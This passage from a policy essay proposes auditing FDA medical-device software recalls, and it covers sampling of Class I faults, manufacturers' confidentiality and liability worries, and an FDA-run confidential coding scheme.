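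A random sample would reveal little about the most dangerous faults. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 778 software recalls, of which only 14 were in Class I, so a random sample of 96 similar recall files would include about two. To study harm, researchers should examine every Class I software recall over several years, together with its injury reports. They could do the same for AI-enabled devices, since Lee and colleagues found only 60 that had been recalled.

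### Confidentiality and liability

The main obstacle is access to the files. Requirements and source code can be trade secrets, which the FDA generally may not release. Manufacturers also worry about lawsuits, because writing "missing requirement" in a recall record gives injured patients evidence that the device was badly designed, while writing "software error" reveals much less. Morgan Lewis already warns companies that AEMS may lead plaintiffs' lawyers to do their own analyses, and Reed Smith, in *FDA AEMS*, expects plaintiffs' experts to use it too.

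Asking companies to volunteer their files would avoid a legal fight but could badly bias the sample. If companies withheld the files for 30% of recalls, and half of the remaining recalls came from specification faults, the true share could be from 35% to 65%, even before sampling error. Companies with embarrassing requirements documents may be the most likely to refuse.

The FDA is better placed to do the audit because its inspectors can already examine many of these records. It could give independent coders access under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals, so that no result identifies a company. Because outsiders could not check the coding themselves, a second team bound by the same agreement could reclassify a random part of the sample and publish how often it agreed with the first. Congress could also bar the use of the audit's classifications as evidence in lawsuits,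 which would give manufacturers less reason to resist. The underlying documents would remain available to courts, so injured patients would lose no evidence that they can obtain today.
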